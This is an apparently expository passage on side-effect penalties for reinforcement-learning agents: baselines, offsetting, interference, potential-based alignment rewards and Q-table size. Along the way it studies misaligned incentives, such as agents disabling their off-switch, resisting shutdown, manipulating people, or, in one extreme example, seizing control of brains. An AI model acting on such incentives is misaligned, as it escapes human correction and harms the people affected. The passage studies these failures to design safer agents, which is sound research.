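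*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for interference. The test removes the task reward, leaving only the penalty or auxiliary reward. If some policy then does better than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

They apply this test to an auxiliary reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. Suppose there are two states, food and no food. Someone eats the food unless the agent intervenes, and it never comes back. A future task is to reach one of the two states, with probability F(food) or F(no food). An agent that guards the food can still complete either task, though the second takes one more step. It gains by guarding the food whenever

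$$F(\text{food}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{no food})$$

With γ = 0.99, the agent interferes unless the task that needs the food gone is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

Their remedy is to run the baseline policy alongside the agent. If the agent could complete a future task in n steps from its current state, and a second agent could complete it in n′ steps from the baseline state, the credit is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. The agent therefore earns no credit for preserving an option that would have disappeared anyway. They prove that this removes interference in deterministic environments, where it gives the same incentives as relative reachability. In stochastic environments, the comparison should use the same random events for both runs, but they don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

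In the Sushi world, an exact version interfered in every episode without the baseline and in none with it. A neural-network approximation was less reliable, cornering the box in 22% of episodes. In a puzzle with three boxes, it averaged 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 with no auxiliary reward.

### Why the length of a change matters

Putting the vase back on the belt is offsetting, in which the agent undoes the benefit of its own task. It happens because the agent pays for a change at every step for as long as the change lasts. If a deviation of size d begins at step t and lasts n steps, the total charge is

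$$\beta d\,\big(\gamma^t + \gamma^{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{t+n-1}\big) = \beta d\,\gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}$$

With γ = 1 this is βdn. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and a broken vase incurs a penalty of 1 per step. The total penalty is 10 if the robot breaks the vase at the first step and 1 if it breaks it at the last. If the robot gains 3 from breaking the vase at any step, it should wait until one of the last two steps, when the total penalty is less than 3. The damage is the same at every step, but no single value of β gives a fixed penalty for breaking the vase.

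Suppose the robot has rescued the vase from the belt and collected its reward of 50. In the inaction baseline the vase is already broken, and the robot could reach that state in 5 steps. With unreachability as the deviation measure and γ_r = 0.99, standing still for the remaining 15 steps incurs a penalty of 15 × 0.049β, or about 0.74β. If the robot puts the vase back, the deviation shrinks to zero over 5 steps and the total penalty is about 0.10β. The robot keeps its reward either way, so a smaller β doesn't remove the incentive to put the vase back.

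One way to prevent offsetting is not to penalise the robot for rescuing the vase. With γ_r = 1 and a penalty only for decreases in reachability, relative reachability doesn't penalise reversible actions, so the robot has nothing to offset. The stepwise baseline is a more general solution. It penalises each transition once, when it happens, so the robot can't reduce its penalty by returning the vase to the belt.

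A penalty based only on the latest action can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks later, the stepwise baseline by then also includes the broken vase, so the agent is not penalised for it. Turner and colleagues therefore use inaction rollouts, which simulate doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, and compare the results.

Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 that rollouts don't always help. In their example, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. With rollouts, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door. Closing the door doesn't cancel that penalty, and once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so it leaves the door open. With the inaction baseline, it would close the door.

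Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, for example by rewarding the agent for as long as the rescued vase is intact. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* argues that a reward large enough to prevent unwanted offsetting may also make the agent ignore side effects once the task is complete. Many tasks have no final state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving rewards after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off.

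### Seven agents in five grid worlds

Turner and colleagues tested similar choices in five worlds. The agent should not wedge a crate in a corner (Options), bump into a pacing person (Damage), disable its off-switch (Correction), put a vase back in danger after rescuing it (Offset), or stop a pallet on its way to a person (Interference).

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
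|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, starting state | passes | passes | fails | passes | fails |
| AUP, inaction | passes | passes | passes | fails | passes |
| AUP, decreases only | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP without a model | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
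| Relative reachability, inaction | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

The results for offsetting and interference agree with those of Krakovna and colleagues. The off-switch case adds a reason to penalise increases as well as decreases in what an agent can attain. An agent can attain more by avoiding shutdown than by accepting it, so a penalty for decreases alone doesn't deter it from avoiding shutdown.

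AUP without a model fails for a different reason. The agent has two steps to disable the switch, and it compares disabling it now with doing nothing for one step. If it does nothing, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so under an auxiliary reward of 1 per step for staying on, the two actions differ in value by only 1. A comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at the γ of 0.996 used here.

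The starting-state baseline prevented agents from disabling the switch in the tests of Krakovna and colleagues, but not in those of Turner and colleagues. The penalty weight, β, may explain the difference. Turner and colleagues used 0.67, and report that their starting-state agent left the switch alone only when the weight was above 1. But in their setup a weight above 1 also stops the agent from finishing ordinary tasks, because reaching the goal ends the episode, removes all auxiliary value and leaves a negative reward of 1 − β.

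The table compares incentives more than learning methods, because all but two of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, which a robot in an office wouldn't have. The exceptions were the agent with no penalty and the agent without a model.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. They compared AUP, using one auxiliary reward learned from random exploration, with a penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. The cell-count penalty prevented more side effects than AUP in two of three static tasks, but the agent earned less task reward with it in all three. The cell-count penalty had an advantage because the hidden score for side effects also counted disturbed cells.

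In the fourth task, new cells kept appearing at random. The agent with the plain count wandered and usually earned nothing. Compared with an agent with no penalty, AUP earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects. A simple distance from the starting state can therefore work well, provided little changes without the agent.

### What remained open

Doing nothing can be harmful, as in Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 example of an agent driving along a winding road, which crashes if it does nothing. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* concludes that the baseline should be a safe policy, and that designing one for continuous control is unsolved. Krakovna and colleagues instead held in 2020 that the baseline represents what happens by default,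 and that a bad default outcome isn't a side effect of the agent's actions. On this view the agent didn't cause the crash, but it still needs a penalty that works before the crash.

In chaotic environments, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A high penalty weight then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low one allows real damage. The 2021 paper suggests comparing the probabilities of outcomes instead of single trajectories, so that chance disturbances average out, though no working version was known at the time. It also criticises rollouts in which the agent does nothing after its current action, because an agent considering a jump, for example, would have to assess it without planning the landing.

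A deeper problem is that the size of a change doesn't determine whether it is bad. The paper gives the example of a chemical plant where the penalty depends on the mass of waste. The agent would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste, and no choice of penalty weight corrects this. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, found a similar conflict in a grid world where a person is trapped in a vat on the agent's shortest path. With only the task reward, the agent smashed the vat to get past and so rescued the person in 98.7% of episodes. A side-effect penalty cut this to 0.3%. Adding a reward for the trapped person's prospects raised it to 99.8%, but that reward separately specifies what the agent should care about.

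The auxiliary values also measure only what the agent itself can achieve. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that attainable utility preservation and the future-task reward therefore protect the agent's own options. Other people may have different options, and they benefit only where their options overlap with the agent's.

Designers often start with a high penalty weight β and lower it until the agent does something useful, but the range of good values can be so narrow that one reduction takes the agent from doing nothing to doing damage. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) instead raise the weight after harmful outcomes and lower it after harmless ones. This keeps the long-run rate of harm near a chosen target if someone can report the harm and a high enough weight makes the agent safe.

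## The alignment reward of 2021 and why it deters side effects

Under a per-step penalty, the cost of a broken vase depends on how early the robot breaks it. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues instead charge for a change once, at the step where it happens, and refund the charge if the agent undoes the change. They define the potential of a state as minus its distance d from the starting state s₀:

$$\Phi(s) = -d(s,s_0)$$

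The alignment reward for a step from s to s′ is the change in this potential:

$$r_A(s,s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = d(s,s_0) - d(s',s_0)$$

The reward is negative for a step that takes the environment further from where it started, positive for a step back towards the start, and 0 if the distance stays the same.

Suppose a broken vase adds 5 to the distance and a wrinkled rug adds 1. A robot wrinkles the rug at step 2, breaks the vase at step 3 and straightens the rug at step 6. Its alignment rewards for those steps are −1, −5 and +1, and every other step gives 0. The total is −5, which is also the potential of the room at the end. Breaking the vase at the last step would give the same total, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

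The distance can't cover the whole environment state, because that includes the agent's own position. If a delivery robot has to carry a box to the far wall, a distance that counted the robot and the box would penalise every delivery. Someone therefore has to decide what the distance should ignore, and the answer depends partly on the task. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues describe their reward as task-independent and not reliant on a human to specify it, which is true of the formula but not of this decision.

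### Three ways through the Doors world

Doors is one of the grid worlds used to test the proposal. The agent loses 1 per move and earns 50 at the goal. The direct route leads through closed doors, and opening or closing a door takes a move. A longer corridor at the side avoids the doors. The designer wants the agent to go through the doors and close them behind it.

The potential is 0 when all the doors are closed and −1 when any door is open. The table compares it with a penalty of 1 for every step that ends with a door open.

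| Path | Moves | Task return | Total per-step penalty | Total change in potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the doors, leaving them open | 6 | 44 | −3 or lower | −1 |
| Through the doors, closing them | 8 | 42 | −3 or lower | 0 |
| Round by the corridor | 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of −3 assumes that the agent has to leave a doorway before it can close the door. The door is then open at the end of three steps: opening it, entering the doorway and leaving the doorway.

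Now suppose the agent uses thresholded lexicographic ordering, with the alignment objective first and a threshold of 0 on its total for the episode. With the per-step penalty, only the corridor reaches the threshold, so the agent takes ten moves to avoid opening a door that it could have closed again. With the change in potential, both the corridor and the eight-move path reach it. The agent then goes through the doors, closing them on the way, because that path has a task return of 42 and the corridor has 40.

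A lower threshold would make the per-step penalty work only if a door was open for fewer steps on the eight-move path than on the six-move path. The designer would also have to know both step counts in advance, and they change with the layout.

A weighted sum doesn't solve the problem either. Let k be the number of steps with a door open on the eight-move path. With weight w on the penalty, this path beats the corridor only if wk is less than 2. It beats the six-move path only if that path has a door open for over 2/w more steps. Since wk is less than 2, 2/w is more than k, so the six-move path would need a door open for more than 2k steps. But k is at least 3, so that is more than six steps, and the path has only six moves. With the change in potential as the penalty, the six-move path scores 44 − w, the eight-move path 42 and the corridor 40, so any weight above 2 gives the behaviour the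 designer wants.

### Why policy invariance doesn't cancel the penalty

With γ = 1, as in Doors, the alignment reward has the form of a shaping reward. If the terminal potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every completed episode from the same start by the same amount. A reward made up only of shaping terms should therefore not favour one policy over another, and an agent that receives it should behave as if it had no alignment objective.

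This would be correct if the terminal potential were zero. On the six-move path through Doors, the agent would lose 1 when it opened the first door. When it stepped onto the goal, the potential would rise from −1 to 0, and the agent would get the 1 back with the doors still open. All three paths would then have an alignment total of 0 and tie at the threshold, so the agent would choose the one with the highest task return, which leaves the doors open.

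The 2021 reward deters this because the goal has the same potential as any other state with the same doors open. Over an episode of T steps with γ = 1, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=-d(s_T,s_0)$$

since the starting state is at distance 0 from itself. Two policies that leave the environment in different conditions can therefore have different totals. The theorem on policy invariance doesn't cover this case, because for episodes that end it requires the terminal potential to be zero. In the counterexample by Grześ, a nonzero terminal potential was a fault, since it drew the agent to the wrong final state. Here the designer wants the final state to matter.

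We can separate the part of the reward that deters damage from the part that is ordinary shaping. The reward for the last step is

$$\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_{T-1}) = \big[0-\Phi(s_{T-1})\big] + \Phi(s_T)$$

The term in brackets is the shaping reward with a terminal potential of zero. The other term is a single penalty for the condition of the environment at the end. Earlier steps contain only shaping. The 2021 reward is therefore equivalent to inspecting the room once, when the robot has finished, and adding a shaping reward that gives the robot earlier feedback about the result of that inspection.

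So policy invariance still applies to part of the reward. For an agent that maximises the alignment return, or a weighted sum of the two returns, applying the penalty earlier than the end of the episode doesn't change which policies are best, but it can make learning easier. A robot that breaks a vase at step 3 of 200 receives a penalty of 5 at step 3, instead of having to work out at step 200 which of its actions caused the penalty.

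In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) study penalties based on a distance between states and prove that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact.

### With discounting

The cancellation is exact only when γ = 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent opens a door on its first move and closes it on its fourth. The loss from opening the door counts in full, but the gain from closing it is multiplied by 0.9³, or 0.729. The alignment total is −0.271, which is below the threshold of 0, so the agent would go back to using the corridor. The designer would have to lower the threshold slightly to allow for this.

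Using the full shaping form, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), would restore the exact cancellation, but the penalty for the final state would then be discounted over the length of the episode. A penalty of 5 for a broken vase would shrink to 1.74 in an episode of 10 steps and 0.61 in one of 20, so a robot that had broken the vase could reduce its penalty by taking longer to finish. In a task that never ends, the penalty would disappear.

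The plain change in potential still works as a deterrent in an endless task. Its discounted sum is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

because Φ(s₀) is 0. The right-hand side is a per-step penalty with a small weight, 1 − γ. If the robot breaks the vase at the first step and never mends it, the small charges add up to 5. If it mends the vase after a few steps, they add up to much less, though not to 0. A designer with a discount factor below 1 therefore has to choose between exact refunds and a penalty that doesn't shrink when the agent delays the end.

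### What the agent can't exploit

An agent can't gain by repeatedly causing damage and repairing it. With γ = 1, the penalty for damage equals the reward for repairing it, whatever distance the designer chooses, so the alignment rewards sum to 0 over any sequence of steps that starts and ends in the same state. A separate bonus for closing doors would fail as the bonus for forward moves did in the loop of three states, because the agent could collect it indefinitely by opening and closing a door.

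The alignment total for a whole episode also can't rise above 0, since no state is closer to the starting state than the starting state. The agent can avoid or recover a loss, but it can't build up a positive total to offset later damage.

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues claim that the potential form gives the agent an incentive to behave correctly and simplifies the state space that the learning algorithm has to consider. The simpler state space matters because an agent with a non-linear utility function generally has to keep track of its past rewards, as *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) explains. Neither benefit is policy invariance, and the alignment reward could not give the agent an incentive to behave correctly if it left every policy's ranking unchanged.

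The claim about correct behaviour also holds less generally than the telescoping sum. The sum guarantees that the agent is penalised only for the final distance. Whether this leads to good behaviour depends on the choice of distance, threshold and baseline state.

### Which baselines give a potential

The cancellation requires a potential, and not every baseline provides one. A simple test when γ = 1 is whether the rewards between two visits to the same state always add up to 0, as they must if the reward is the change in some function of the state.

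The starting-state baseline passes because s₀ stays fixed during an episode, so each state has one distance from it. If episodes begin in different states, the agent must also know which one it started from, since the same room layout may count as undamaged in one episode and damaged in another.

The inaction baseline changes over time. If s′_t is the state that would exist at step t if the agent had done nothing, the potential becomes

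$$\Phi_t(s) = -d(s,s'_t)$$

The changes from Φ_t(s_t) to Φ_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) still telescope when summed, as they do with Devlin and Kudenko's changing potentials, and the total is −d(s_T, s′_T). But the potential now depends on the time step as well as the state, so a table for 1,000 states and 50-step episodes could need 50,000 rows instead of 1,000. If chance affects what would have happened without the agent, the time step isn't enough to determine the baseline.

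Telescoping doesn't remove the incentive for offsetting either. Suppose a vase on a conveyor belt would fall and break at step 12, and the robot rescues it at step 5. A vase that is whole in one state and broken in the other adds 5 to the distance. At step 12 the vase breaks in the baseline, and the robot loses 5 for having done its task, although nothing in the room has changed. It loses this once instead of at every step, and it can avoid the loss by ending the episode before step 12 or recover it afterwards by breaking the vase.

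The stepwise inaction baseline fails the test. When the agent opens a door, the room differs by 1 from what it would have been if the agent had done nothing at that step. When the agent closes the door, the room again differs by 1 from the baseline, where the door stays open. The agent has returned the room to its original condition but received a total penalty of 2, which no potential can produce. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping therefore has a reason to leave it open, since closing it adds another penalty of 1.

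*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) gives the example of a car that has accelerated towards a red light and will keep rolling if the agent does nothing. If the car would hit a pedestrian by default, the stepwise baseline gives the agent no reason to brake. A starting-state potential would penalise the collision, provided its distance measure accounted for pedestrians.

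The discussion under Vika's post includes a way to avoid the dependence on time. The designer could simulate doing nothing, pick one state from that simulation, and use it as the baseline throughout. This would give an ordinary potential on states. But the choice of state would matter a great deal, because in the conveyor belt example the simulated vase is whole before step 12 and broken after it.

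A participant in that discussion proposed comparing each new state with the state just before it. This resembles the 2021 reward, but it measures d(s_{t+1}, s_t) instead of the difference between two distances from s₀. This penalty adds up every change, so opening a door and closing it again gives a total of 2. Another participant, TurnTrout, warned that with a measure based on what the agent could achieve, this baseline would also give the agent a strong incentive to avoid being shut down, because it can still avoid shutdown in the state just before.

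Of these baselines, only a fixed reference state gives the agent a potential that depends solely on the current state. But the agent is then responsible for every change since the start, including those it didn't cause.

### Other people's changes

The interference that Krakovna and colleagues found with starting-state baselines remains when the penalty is based on a potential. The potential falls when a person eats the sushi, so the agent still has a reason to take the dish away first. Penalising the agent once for the missing sushi makes the penalty smaller than penalising it at every step, but with a threshold of 0, any loss is enough to make the agent interfere.

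A lower threshold causes a different problem. Suppose the threshold is −1 and a visitor leaves an umbrella in the hall, which adds 1 to the distance and uses up the robot's allowance. If the robot throws the umbrella out of the house, it recovers 1 and can then wrinkle the rug without falling below the threshold. The distance adds these changes together as if they were the same kind of thing, although one doesn't make up for the other.

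Excluding other people's actions from the penalty has a drawback too. A comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures* points out that an agent that isn't penalised for human reactions to its actions has an incentive to manipulate people, because it can then cause its effects through them. With a starting-state potential, a robot that persuades someone to break the vase loses as much as if it had broken the vase itself. But it loses the same amount if the person breaks the vase without any encouragement, so this penalty also gives it a reason to control people.

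### Judging only the final state

Cancelling the penalty for an open door once it is closed is sensible, because a door that was open for three steps has usually harmed nobody. But the same rule applies to changes that do harm while they last. A robot could block a fire exit for most of the day and move away before the episode ended, or lock someone in a room and later let them out. If the distance covers only the positions of objects and people, both episodes have an alignment total of 0. A per-step penalty would at least penalise a longer imprisonment more.

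The designer can make the distance measure count some lasting effects, such as an injury, but the person's lost afternoon is harder to detect from a description of the room's final state.

Damage that happens after the episode ends causes the opposite difficulty. Vika describes an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. With a starting-state potential, the agent loses 5 when the vase hits the ground, but only if the episode is still running. If the agent finishes its task while the vase is in the air, it avoids this loss, because the final state contains an unbroken vase in an unusual place. The same applies to a tap left running or a candle left next to a curtain.

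A designer could keep measuring for some time after the agent finishes, or simulate what happens next and compare the result with the starting state. Continued measurement delays the end of every episode, and other people may change things in the meantime. Simulation requires a model of the environment, which an agent that learns a table of Q-values doesn't otherwise need.

### The choice of distance

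All of these totals depend on a distance that somebody has to choose. *Worrying about the Vase* criticises measures based on the movement of particles because random effects elsewhere in the universe would dominate them, and because they needn't have anything to do with events on Earth. A smaller list of features, like the doors in the grid world, avoids this, but somebody again has to decide what matters.

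In the comments on Vika's post, Armstrong contrasts a pedestrian's death, which is a terrible change, with a pigeon flying off the road, which is a trivial one. A distance that counts changed features gives both a value of 1. Vika replies that measures based on lost options can distinguish them, since killing the pedestrian removes more options than making the pigeon fly. The 2021 reward measures how far the state has moved, so it cannot distinguish the two changes if the distance is a simple count.

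Holtman doubts that tuning a measure of lost options would be enough. He asks how an agent should choose between driving over one human, some number of pigeons and some number of cats, a choice on which people have very particular views. Vika accepts that impact measures probably can't avoid using some information about what things mean to people, but thinks an agent might learn it by observing how people have arranged the world. A designer could use this information to set weights in the distance. The sum would still telescope, because it does so for any fixed distance from the starting state.

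Better weights don't help much if the agent can't get close to the baseline. *low impact versus low side effects* considers an AI that is supposed to bring about a world without cancer and without terrible side effects. If it can't reach such a world, it has to choose among worlds that fall short, based on which is closest under the distance measure. In the article's deliberately extreme example, the easiest way to get closer might be to take control of everyone's brain, which would add to the distance in only a few variables. The risk is greatest when the desired world is very different from the present one. A robot that only has to leave an office as it found it faces a milder version, such as having to break either a cheap vase or a family heirloom when both count equally in the distance.

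Vamplew, Foale and colleagues say that a designer could combine the potential with a reward specified by a human, and they do not present the potential as a complete description of what people want. The 2021 work uses a single alignment objective for simplicity, but a second one could subtract 10 whenever the robot locked someone in, without giving the 10 back when it let them out. The potential would still cover changes that nobody had listed.

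Krakovna suggested a related combination in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research. She thought a reward function with an explicit part for low impact, learned from information about human preferences, might be easier to interpret.

Adding a human-specified reward deals only with harms that someone has foreseen, so the agent still receives no net penalty for an unforeseen harm that it later reverses. The combined objective is also less simple than the potential alone, because the current state no longer determines the agent's total. For example, two robots can stand in identical rooms after one of them has locked someone in and let them out. Their potentials are equal, but their totals on the new objective differ by 10.

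## Why the Q-values need only the environment state

An agent that limits its total loss has to know how much it has already lost. Two robots in identical rooms may have to act differently if one of them locked someone in earlier and took a loss of 10 that it can't recover. A Q-table with one row per environment state gives both robots the same Q-values. Designers usually solve this by adding the past rewards to the state, which can greatly increase the number of rows. If the alignment reward equals the change in a potential, the environment state already contains the information about past losses that the agent needs.

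### Two histories, one state

A robot stands in a hall between two closed doors. It receives a penalty of 1 for every step that ends with a door open, and it uses thresholded lexicographic ordering with a threshold of −4 on its alignment total. To reach the goal, it can go through the second door and close it again, which takes 5 moves and leaves the door open for 3 steps, or it can follow a corridor, which takes 8 moves and opens no doors. As in the Doors world, each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a reward of 50.

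The robot may have entered the hall by another corridor and received no penalty so far, or it may have come through the first door and received a penalty of 3 before closing it.

| Penalty so far | Alignment total, second door | Alignment total, corridor | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | second door (task value 45, against 42) |
| −3 | −6 | −3 | corridor |

The hall and everything ahead of the robot look the same in both cases. But the best action differs, because the robot can accept a further loss of 3 only if it hasn't already lost 3. A policy based only on the hall would have to break the threshold in one case or waste three moves in the other.

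Vamplew and Foale give an example with a different utility function, the smaller of two people's total rewards, which a designer might choose for fairness. The agent's first action earns 4 for one person or the other, with equal probability. The agent then chooses who gets the next 4. An agent that remembers the first reward gives the second to the other person, so the utility is 4 in every episode. An agent that doesn't remember, even if it chooses at random, gives both rewards to the same person half the time. The utility is 0 in those episodes, and the average over all episodes is 2.

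A weighted sum avoids the problem because each action's score is the weighted reward so far, which is the same for every action, plus the weighted reward still to come. With a weight of 0.5 on the door penalty, the second door scores 45 − 1.5 = 43.5 and the corridor scores 42. If the robot has already lost 3, both scores fall by 1.5 and it makes the same choice. A cap can turn a difference between two actions into a tie, depending on how close the agent already is to the threshold.

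The past also makes no difference if the agent always reaches a given state with the same accumulated reward. Vamplew and Foale give fully deterministic environments as an example, since a fixed policy then always takes the same path. They add that Q-learning may still need the accumulated return in these environments, because the agent uses it to select actions. An agent that is still learning also tries different routes, so it can enter the hall with either total.

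### Adding past rewards to the state

Joining the accumulated return to the environment state gives the augmented state, a term that Vamplew and Foale trace to a 2006 paper by Geibel:

$$P_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\mathbf{r}_i, \qquad s_t^A = (s_t, P_t)$$

Here **r**_i is the vector of rewards for step i, so P_t has one component per objective.

Vamplew and colleagues, in their work on value-based methods, set out how a Q-learning agent uses this. After each step the agent adds the new reward, discounted to the start of the episode, to P. It looks up the Q-values for its new augmented state and estimates the return of the whole episode for each action:

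$$V(s_t^A,a) = P_t + \gamma^t\,Q(s_t^A,a)$$

The Q-table contains only future rewards. Each time the agent chooses an action, it adds past rewards to these values and applies the utility function to the resulting estimates to find the action it prefers. It then updates its Q-values in the usual way.

The Q-values also have to depend on the augmented state, because the agent's future return from the hall depends on what it will do there. The future alignment return from the hall is −3 for a robot with no penalty so far and 0 for a robot that has already lost 3. If experience from both cases updated the same row, the entries for earlier actions would drift between the two and might be accurate for neither.

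### How the potential replaces the memory

Because changes in a potential telescope, the accumulated alignment return at step t, without discounting, is

$$P_{A,t} = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0)$$

whatever route the agent took. Anyone who knows the starting state can calculate this number from the current state. The total to compare with the threshold is

$$V_A(s_t,a) = \Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_0) + Q_A(s_t,a)$$

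In the 2021 proposal Φ(s₀) is 0, so the agent only has to add Φ(s_t) to its Q-value.

The agent doesn't need to remember how much task reward it has collected either, provided that reward has no cap of its own. The ordering compares primary values only when actions tie on alignment, and the task reward already collected adds the same amount to each of those values. The preferred action therefore depends only on the environment state. If every later choice also depends only on the state, so do the expected future rewards, and Q_A and Q_P each need only one row per environment state.

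The sum also has a simple meaning in a task that ends. Q_A(s_t, a) is then the expected final potential minus the present one. Adding Φ(s_t) cancels the present one, so

$$V_A(s_t,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s_T)\big] - \Phi(s_0)$$

The agent is comparing the condition in which each action is expected to leave the room.

### What happens if the agent compares Q_A alone

Although the table needs only the environment state, the comparison must include Φ(s_t), even with a threshold of 0. The Doors world shows this. Suppose the agent has just passed through a door that is still open, so the potential is −1.

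| Action | Q_A | Φ(s) + Q_A |
|---|---|---|
| Close the door, then go on | +1 | 0 |
| Go on and leave it open | 0 | −1 |

If the agent uses the right-hand column, it closes the door, because only that action reaches the threshold. If it uses Q_A alone, it caps +1 at 0, so the actions tie and it leaves the door open to save a move.

The error then affects the agent's first decision. Since the agent would leave the door open, opening it has a Q_A of −1 at the start of the episode, which is below the threshold. So the agent takes the ten-move corridor, as it did with the per-step penalty, even though closing the door behind it would now cancel the penalty for opening it.

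With a lower threshold, the agent can also exceed its limit after an accident. For example, suppose a robot with a threshold of −1 has wrinkled one rug by chance and can either cross a second rug or walk round it. Crossing has a Q_A of −1, so it is acceptable judged by Q_A alone, but it would bring the total to −2. If the robot includes the potential, it walks round the rug.

### One inspection at the end

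A designer could also avoid storing past rewards by inspecting the environment once, on the last step, and applying the whole penalty then. The accumulated alignment return would be 0 at every decision, so the agent could compare Q_A with the threshold directly. Vamplew and Foale list rewards that arrive only on the last step as another case where the agent may not need an augmented state.

The two designs differ in the agent's initial estimates. If both tables start at zero, the estimates with the final inspection predict no damage at all, even when the agent is next to a broken vase. With the potential, the agent adds Φ(s_t) to a Q-value of zero, so its estimates predict that the room will stay as it is. Wiewiora's result implies that this is the only difference between the designs when γ = 1. The final inspection is therefore the fairer comparison for a claim about table size, and the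 potential's advantage over it is faster learning.

### Counting the rows

BreakableBottles, one of the 2021 grid worlds, is small enough to count. The agent moves along a row of five cells, carrying bottles from one end to the other, and may drop some on the way. Its environment state records four things:

- its location, with 5 possibilities
- the number of bottles it is carrying, which is 0, 1 or 2
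- the number it has delivered, which is 0 or 1
- whether each of the three middle cells has a bottle on the ground, with 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possibilities

That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 240 states. MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public implementation of the same task, has 360 because it also includes states in which the agent has delivered both bottles. The episode is over by then, so a Q-table needs only 240 rows. With three actions (left, right and pick up), the table has 720 entries for each objective.

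If the designer replaced the potential with a penalty of 1 for every step that ends with a bottle on the ground, the number of augmented states would have no upper limit. An episode ends only when the agent has delivered two bottles, so an agent that dropped one and then wandered about could accumulate any whole number of penalties. If the designer also stopped each episode after 100 steps, the agent could have 0 to 99 past penalties at its last decision, giving 100 possible totals and up to 24,000 rows. Many of these rows would never occur, but the agent would have to learn each of the others separately. For example, what it learned with 4 past penalties would not correct the row for the same cell and bottles with 5.

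With the potential, the environment state already determines the accumulated return, so adding that return to the state creates no new cases. For example, if Φ is 0 when the floor is clear and −1 when any bottle is on it, each of the 8 floor patterns determines the accumulated return.

The 24,000 figure is a worst case that a careful designer could reduce. Per-step penalties never increase the total, so an agent that has reached its threshold will stay at or below it. From then on, the cap has no effect and the past adds the same amount to every action, so all such totals can share a row. With a threshold of −10, the agent only has to distinguish the totals 0 to −9 and "−10 or worse", which gives 240 × 11 = 2,640 rows. With a threshold of 0, every total is in the shared group, so 240 rows are enough.

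The potential makes the Q-table smaller only when the designer allows some damage, because a per-step penalty with a threshold of 0 needs no memory. At that threshold, the potential's advantage is that the agent can open a door and close it again without failing. If some damage is allowed, per-step penalties could also be fractions, such as 0.3 for a wrinkled rug and 0.45 for a scratched table, and the agent would have to store many more totals or round them.

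### Objectives that still need a memory

Without discounting, if the accumulated return depends only on the current state, the rewards must be potential-based. If every route from the start to a state s gives the same total, that total is a function of s, and each reward is the change in this function from one state to the next. A designer can therefore check whether an objective is potential-based by asking whether two routes to the same state could give different totals.

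The check is easy to apply to BreakableBottles because MO-Gymnasium splits its primary reward into two parts. The first is a fixed reward for each bottle delivered. The state records how many bottles the agent has delivered, so the agent can get the accumulated return for this part without extra memory, as it can for the alignment return. The second part is −1 for each time step. The agent can be in the same cell with the same bottles after 5 steps or after 15, so the state doesn't determine this total.

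This doesn't matter for an agent that only maximises its task return, but it does if the designer caps the task return, for example by asking for at least 30 points and then as little disturbance as possible. An agent that has used 15 steps may have to hurry where one that has used 5 has time to be careful. The state then has to include the number of steps taken, and a limit of 100 steps brings the table back to as many as 24,000 rows.

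The same applies to the second alignment objective suggested for the robot that locks someone in. Its loss of 10 per incident is permanent, so the agent has to keep track of how many incidents have occurred. If the threshold allows none, the agent only needs to record whether an incident has occurred, which doubles the size of the Q-table.

### Episodes that start in different states

BreakableBottles always begins with a clear floor. If each of the three middle cells could start with or without a bottle, there would be 8 possible starting floors, and storing the starting floor would increase the table to as many as 240 × 8 = 1,920 rows.

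A designer could reduce the number of rows by measuring every episode against the same bottle-free floor. If Φ is minus the number of bottles on the ground, the agent needs to remember only Φ(s₀), which has four possible values, so 960 rows are enough. The agent subtracts Φ(s₀) from the current potential to find the change since the start of the episode.

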